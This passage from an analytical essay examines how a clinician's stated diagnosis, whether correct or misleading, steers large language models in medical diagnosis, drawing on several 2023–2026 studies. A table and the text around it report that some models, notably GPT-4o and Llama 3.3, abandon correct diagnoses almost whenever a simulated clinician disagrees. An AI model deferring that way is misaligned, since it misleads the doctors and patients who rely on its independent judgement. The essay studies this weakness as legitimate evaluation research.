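The two groups of 26 are not all the same patients, since CaBot named the disease for 13 in one group and 8 in the other. Buckley and colleagues call the 26 letters with no mention of the diagnosis "another subset" without explaining how they relate to the 72. But they retrieved only 84 letters and excluded 12, so these 26 almost certainly belong to the 72.

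If so, the remaining 46 letters presumably did mention the diagnosis, and CaBot named it for 38 of them (82.6%). The comparison would then be 83% with a mention against 31% without, a wider gap than 64% against 31%, because the 64% includes the letters without a mention.

Copying could explain much of this 52-point gap, but the patients probably differ as well. A doctor can name a disease only if something about the patient suggests it, so the letters that mention the diagnosis may describe more recognisable illnesses. CaBot might have done better on these letters even with the name deleted. It also failed to name the disease for 8 of the 46, so it didn't always copy the diagnosis. Some letters may have mentioned the disease only as one that doctors had ruled out.

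The network also never confirmed the diagnoses it had only suggested. If a referring doctor writes that she suspects a certain gene, the network's reviewers agree, and CaBot repeats it, CaBot's answer is scored as correct even though nobody has confirmed that the gene is responsible. CaBot's answers matched suggested diagnoses more often than those the network had reached by evaluation, but with so few patients that difference could be due to chance. The subgroup figures also suggest that two of the 35 correct first choices reported for the whole group matched only the broad disease category.

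Deleting the diagnosis from the 46 letters and running CaBot again would show how much it had relied on seeing the diagnosis named. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes this kind of masking, in which researchers removed the admitting, imaging and pathology diagnoses from records but kept the descriptions of what the scans and specimens showed. Comparing masked and unmasked versions of the same records would keep differences between patients from affecting the result.

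The 8 of 26 result is more relevant to a doctor who has run out of ideas, because these patients had remained undiagnosed after extensive evaluation and their letters didn't name the disease. Naming it for nearly a third of them would be very useful, although the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 52%, and the doctor would still have to pick the right diagnosis from CaBot's list.

### The same case with and without an opinion

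Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, avoided comparing different patients by adding an opinion to the same case. They identified 78 NEJM Case Records published between January 2024 and January 2026. A clinician excluded 17, mostly because the opening presentation didn't contain enough information to reach the diagnosis. The researchers ended each of the remaining 61 cases before any explicit clinical reasoning.

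Each model read three versions of each case. The first contained only the case. The second added an expert's differential diagnosis, which included the correct diagnosis, and the expert's recommended next steps. A medical student had extracted these from the published discussion, and a clinician had checked them. In the third, misleading version, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the differential and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest.

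Lopez and colleagues instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. They tested 21 configurations of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen. Many of the configurations differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration answered every version of every case 20 times.

The expert's input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. All 21 configurations improved, with gains ranging from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting to 44.2 for a Qwen3 model without reasoning. The misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning lost none.

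The harm from the misleading list is a little odd, since the list contained no argument against the right disease. The models may have treated the disease's absence from the list as evidence that a colleague had considered the case and found that disease unlikely. The format could also be responsible, because the models could list only three to seven diagnoses and each one they copied took a place that the correct diagnosis might have had. The bad next steps may have misled them too. Lopez and colleagues changed the list and the steps together, so the results don't show which mattered more.

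### Telling repetition from reasoning

A model working alone will often list some of the same diseases as an expert. Lopez and colleagues therefore measured the overlap between the two lists when the model had only the case, and subtracted it from the overlap after the model had read the expert's input. The difference, which is the extra agreement that came from exposure to the expert, ranged from about 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning to 48.5 for the Qwen3 model without reasoning.

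This measures how far the expert's list influenced the model, but a model that rated the expert's suggestions highly on their merits would also move towards the list. Lopez and colleagues regard this as an inherent limitation of any study in which the clinician's input contains the correct answer.

That may be slightly too pessimistic, because the expert's list also contained wrong diagnoses. A model that simply copies should adopt right and wrong entries at similar rates, while one that checks each suggestion should favour the right one. After exposure, Qwen3 listed the correct diagnosis 44.2 points more often and the clinician's entries in general 48.5 points more often, which looks a lot like copying. This comparison is rough because the model may have listed the correct diagnosis more or less often than the other entries before exposure. Researchers could improve it by adding to the expert's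 list some diseases that the findings clearly rule out.

The results also showed some sign of reasoning. The expert's input made all 21 configurations more likely to rank the correct diagnosis *first*, which copying a whole list wouldn't do unless the correct diagnosis was already near the top.

#### Arguing with the model

In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose a final diagnosis and then had a simulated clinician disagree. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. A model that weighs the evidence should change its diagnosis more often when its first choice was wrong.

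| Model | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama accepted almost any suggested diagnosis. GPT-4o even replaced a correct diagnosis 78.5% of the time with one that no expert would have considered. GPT-5 without reasoning also changed its answers easily, but its acceptance rate was about 41 points higher for good advice than for bad. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead and also much harder to correct. The gap doesn't measure judgement alone, because the two columns come from different sets of answers, and a case that a model has already got wrong may be difficult for other reasons.

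Doctors often write a suspicion in a chart without giving reasons, as Mrs Doyle's doctor did with "?GCA". When a simulated clinician suggested a wrong diagnosis, the effect of leaving out the reasons depended on the model. GPT-5 without reasoning switched to the wrong diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons, and 16.5% of the time when the clinician gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched more often without reasons, 73.9% of the time compared with 42.9%. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may have treated an unexplained diagnosis as authoritative and examined an explained one more critically.

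*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes a related design, in which two notes differ by one sentence, and that sentence contains an error in one of them. A model that approves both notes, or rejects both, is giving a default answer. The same design would work for suspicions. Mrs Doyle's note could be written once with "?GCA" and once with "?tension headache". If the model diagnosed whichever condition the note named, its answer would depend on the doctor's opinion, whereas if it diagnosed arteritis both times, its answer would be based on the symptoms.

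#### Whether the question mark helps

Lopez and colleagues also tried adding a statement that the clinician wasn't confident. With this statement, misleading input no longer worsened the lists of possible diagnoses from GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and good input still improved them. The statement didn't reliably restore the correct diagnosis to first place. The result suggests that doctors who ask a model for help should say when they are unsure, and that an editor who deletes the question mark from "?GCA" may change the model's answer.

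Hedged suspicions can still spread through a chart. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) found that when AI-written notes contained possible diagnoses that the patient's record didn't support, some of them reappeared in summaries that another model wrote from the record. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and found 10 such cases, all still described as "possible". Since the researchers chose the pairs from different categories, 10 in 24 isn't an estimate of how often this happens. They also inserted synthetic AI text into hospital records from before language models existed, so the rate in current charts could be quite different.

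A patient's stated suspicion can also mislead a model. In *Language models are susceptible to incorrect patient self-diagnosis in medical applications*, Ziaei and Schmidgall (2023) added patients' own diagnoses to US medical exam questions and reported that incorrect diagnoses sharply reduced the accuracy of the models of the time. More recently, physicians who reviewed models' answers to patients' questions for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when someone asked about an assumed diagnosis, such as lymphoma, a model might still answer as if the diagnosis were correct, without asking about the broader symptoms.

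### Curated input as realistic use

A defender of curated tests could reply that they are still realistic. Doctors summarise a patient before consulting a colleague, and they will presumably do the same with a model. If they always do, a test that supplies a doctor's summary matches how the model will be used. On this view, it would be unfair to test the model on a month of untidy notes that no one intends to give it.

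This is a good defence of one kind of use. Buckley and colleagues propose systems like CaBot for second opinions on undiagnosed patients, and a specialist in the same situation would get a referral letter. The defence doesn't cover a patient using a chatbot alone or a program that processes raw charts.

Even when a doctor supplies the information, it may not resemble a published case. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) evaluated a tool that 16 primary care clinics in Kenya used between July and September 2024, in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. When a clinician pressed a button in the electronic record, the software sent the visit's notes to GPT-4o, which replied with comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. Trained physicians later reviewed 1,469 of the records and judged that 23% of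 the initial notes were totally inadequate or needed significant improvement.

The defence also depends on how often the doctor is right. Let p be the share of cases in which the doctor's list contains the correct diagnosis. Using the averages from Lopez and colleagues, the expected change in how often the model includes the correct diagnosis is

20.4p − 5.4(1 − p) percentage points.

This is positive whenever p is above about 21%, so showing the model the doctor's opinion would usually raise its average accuracy. But the 20.4-point gain occurs when the doctor has already thought of the right disease, and the doctor learns little from seeing it repeated. A doctor who really needs help is likely to have a list without the right disease, and then the opinion can only make the model less accurate.

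The models often found the correct diagnosis despite the misleading input. GPT-5 without reasoning included it in 65.1% of its answers, and Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning in 73.7%. These results would be impressive for a second opinion if the rest of the information were what a mistaken doctor would have supplied, but it came from an NEJM case.

### When the curator is mistaken

Suppose Mrs Doyle's doctor had settled on tension headache early in the visit. The doctor would probably have asked about stress and sleep, heard about the sister, and never asked about combing hair or chewing. The summary would read "72F, headache 5/52, poor sleep, family stress, ?tension headache". Deleting "?tension headache" would remove the mistaken opinion, but the model would still have no information about her scalp or jaw.

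The misleading version used by Lopez and colleagues changed only the opinion and the proposed next steps. The findings still came from a case written by people who knew the answer, and a clinician had confirmed that a reader could reach the diagnosis from them. A mistaken doctor's summary would therefore probably do more harm than the average loss of 5.4 points measured here.

The same study includes opinions from real doctors who got the diagnosis wrong. In an earlier experiment, 28 clinicians had worked on six unpublished cases and submitted 92 sets of diagnoses and next steps. In 25 of these, the correct diagnosis was missing from the list and the proposed steps wouldn't have led to it. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o each of these 25 submissions with its original case, and ran each one 20 times.

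Without the clinicians' input, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 482 of 500 runs (96.4%). With it, the total fell to 306 (61.2%). Nearly all of the loss came from one case, in which nine clinicians had missed the diagnosis. GPT-4o's rate on that case fell from 90.0% to 2.2%. On another case it fell from 100% to 77.5%, and on the remaining three it stayed at 100%. Clinicians' real mistaken opinions can evidently do serious harm to a model's accuracy, but this evidence comes from one suggestible model from 2024 and essentially one case. GPT-4o also had the full case each time, with findings that somebody else had selected.

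#### Notes by doctors who were wrong

The Kenyan study comes closer to testing what happens when the curator is mistaken, because GPT-4o read the clinicians' own notes. The reviewing physicians had safety concerns about 547 of the 1,469 initial notes, including 230 that omitted a critical alternative diagnosis and 120 that gave an incorrect diagnosis.

GPT-4o doesn't seem to have repeated most of these mistakes. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of its replies, of which 37 omitted a critical diagnosis and 17 gave an incorrect one. If it had endorsed every wrong diagnosis in the notes, the reviewers should have found many more than 17. In one record, a clinician had diagnosed a 25-year-old woman with only acute rhinitis. GPT-4o identified anaemia with small red cells from her blood results and suggested iron deficiency, which the clinician added to the notes.

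GPT-4o did well here, although it was the most easily misled model in Lopez and colleagues' main test. The Kenyan tool asked it to give feedback on a clinician's work, whereas Lopez and colleagues showed it a clinician's list and asked for its own diagnosis. Asking for criticism may make a model less likely to agree. The patients were also very different. Many had coughs or stomach complaints, and few had the rare conditions common in NEJM cases.

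But the reviewers judged the notes and the replies from the records, so they could recognise a wrong diagnosis only if the record contained something that contradicted it, such as the anaemic woman's blood results. If a clinician had failed to ask the decisive question, the diagnosis could look reasonable to both the reviewers and GPT-4o. The study therefore shows that a model can correct a doctor who recorded the right findings and misread them. It provides much less evidence that a model can correct a doctor who never found them.

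*The relevance of clinical skills in an era of large language models* (Faustinella, Nguyen and Liaw, 2025) describes such a patient. A 67-year-old man had five months of abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, fatigue, weight loss and back pain. He visited several clinics and emergency departments. He apparently never mentioned that his skin had darkened, and several clinicians failed to notice it. He had Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little hormone. Darkened skin is one of its hallmarks.

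The researchers later asked ChatGPT for a differential diagnosis of abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, weakness and back pain. It ranked Addison's disease last of eight diagnoses. When they added "hyperpigmentation", a finding that a clinician would have to notice, it ranked Addison's disease first.

This evidence still comes from a single patient, and the researchers wrote both prompts after they knew the diagnosis. Their first prompt also left out details from the chart, including the weight loss, the five months of illness and some abnormal test results that, by their own account, suggested adrenal insufficiency. A model that read the whole chart might have found the disease even if no one had noticed the patient's skin, so for this man a doctor's short summary could have been worse than the untidy record.

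RaDaR, the rare-disease model, listed the correct disease before the doctors suspected it for most of the patients whose records it read visit by visit. This is some evidence that doctors can record enough for a model to recognize a disease they haven't yet thought of. However, all these patients eventually got a diagnosis, and patients whose doctors never record the decisive findings may never enter such a study.

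A stated suspicion can also stop those findings from reaching the record. Healio's *How anchoring bias can impact ED diagnoses* (2023) reports a study of emergency patients with congestive heart failure. Doctors were less likely to test for a blood clot in the lung when the reason for the visit, recorded before they saw the patient, mentioned heart failure. The mention was not significantly associated with whether the patient turned out to have a clot. A model that later read these charts would find heart failure named at the top and, in some of them, no test result that could point to another diagnosis.

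None of these studies tested a model on both a complete summary by a doctor who had misdiagnosed the patient and a better summary of the same patient. Researchers could do this with records from *Screening for Emergency Department Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis Using Large Language Models*, for which emergency physicians reviewed samples of visits that had warning signs of a missed diagnosis, such as a return within 72 hours that ended in admission. They could give a model the first doctor's note from each confirmed miss, once as written and once without the stated diagnosis. If the model succeeded only on the second version, the doctor's opinion had misled it. If it failed on both, they could add the findings that were present at the first visit but discovered only at the return visit, and see whether the model then succeeded.
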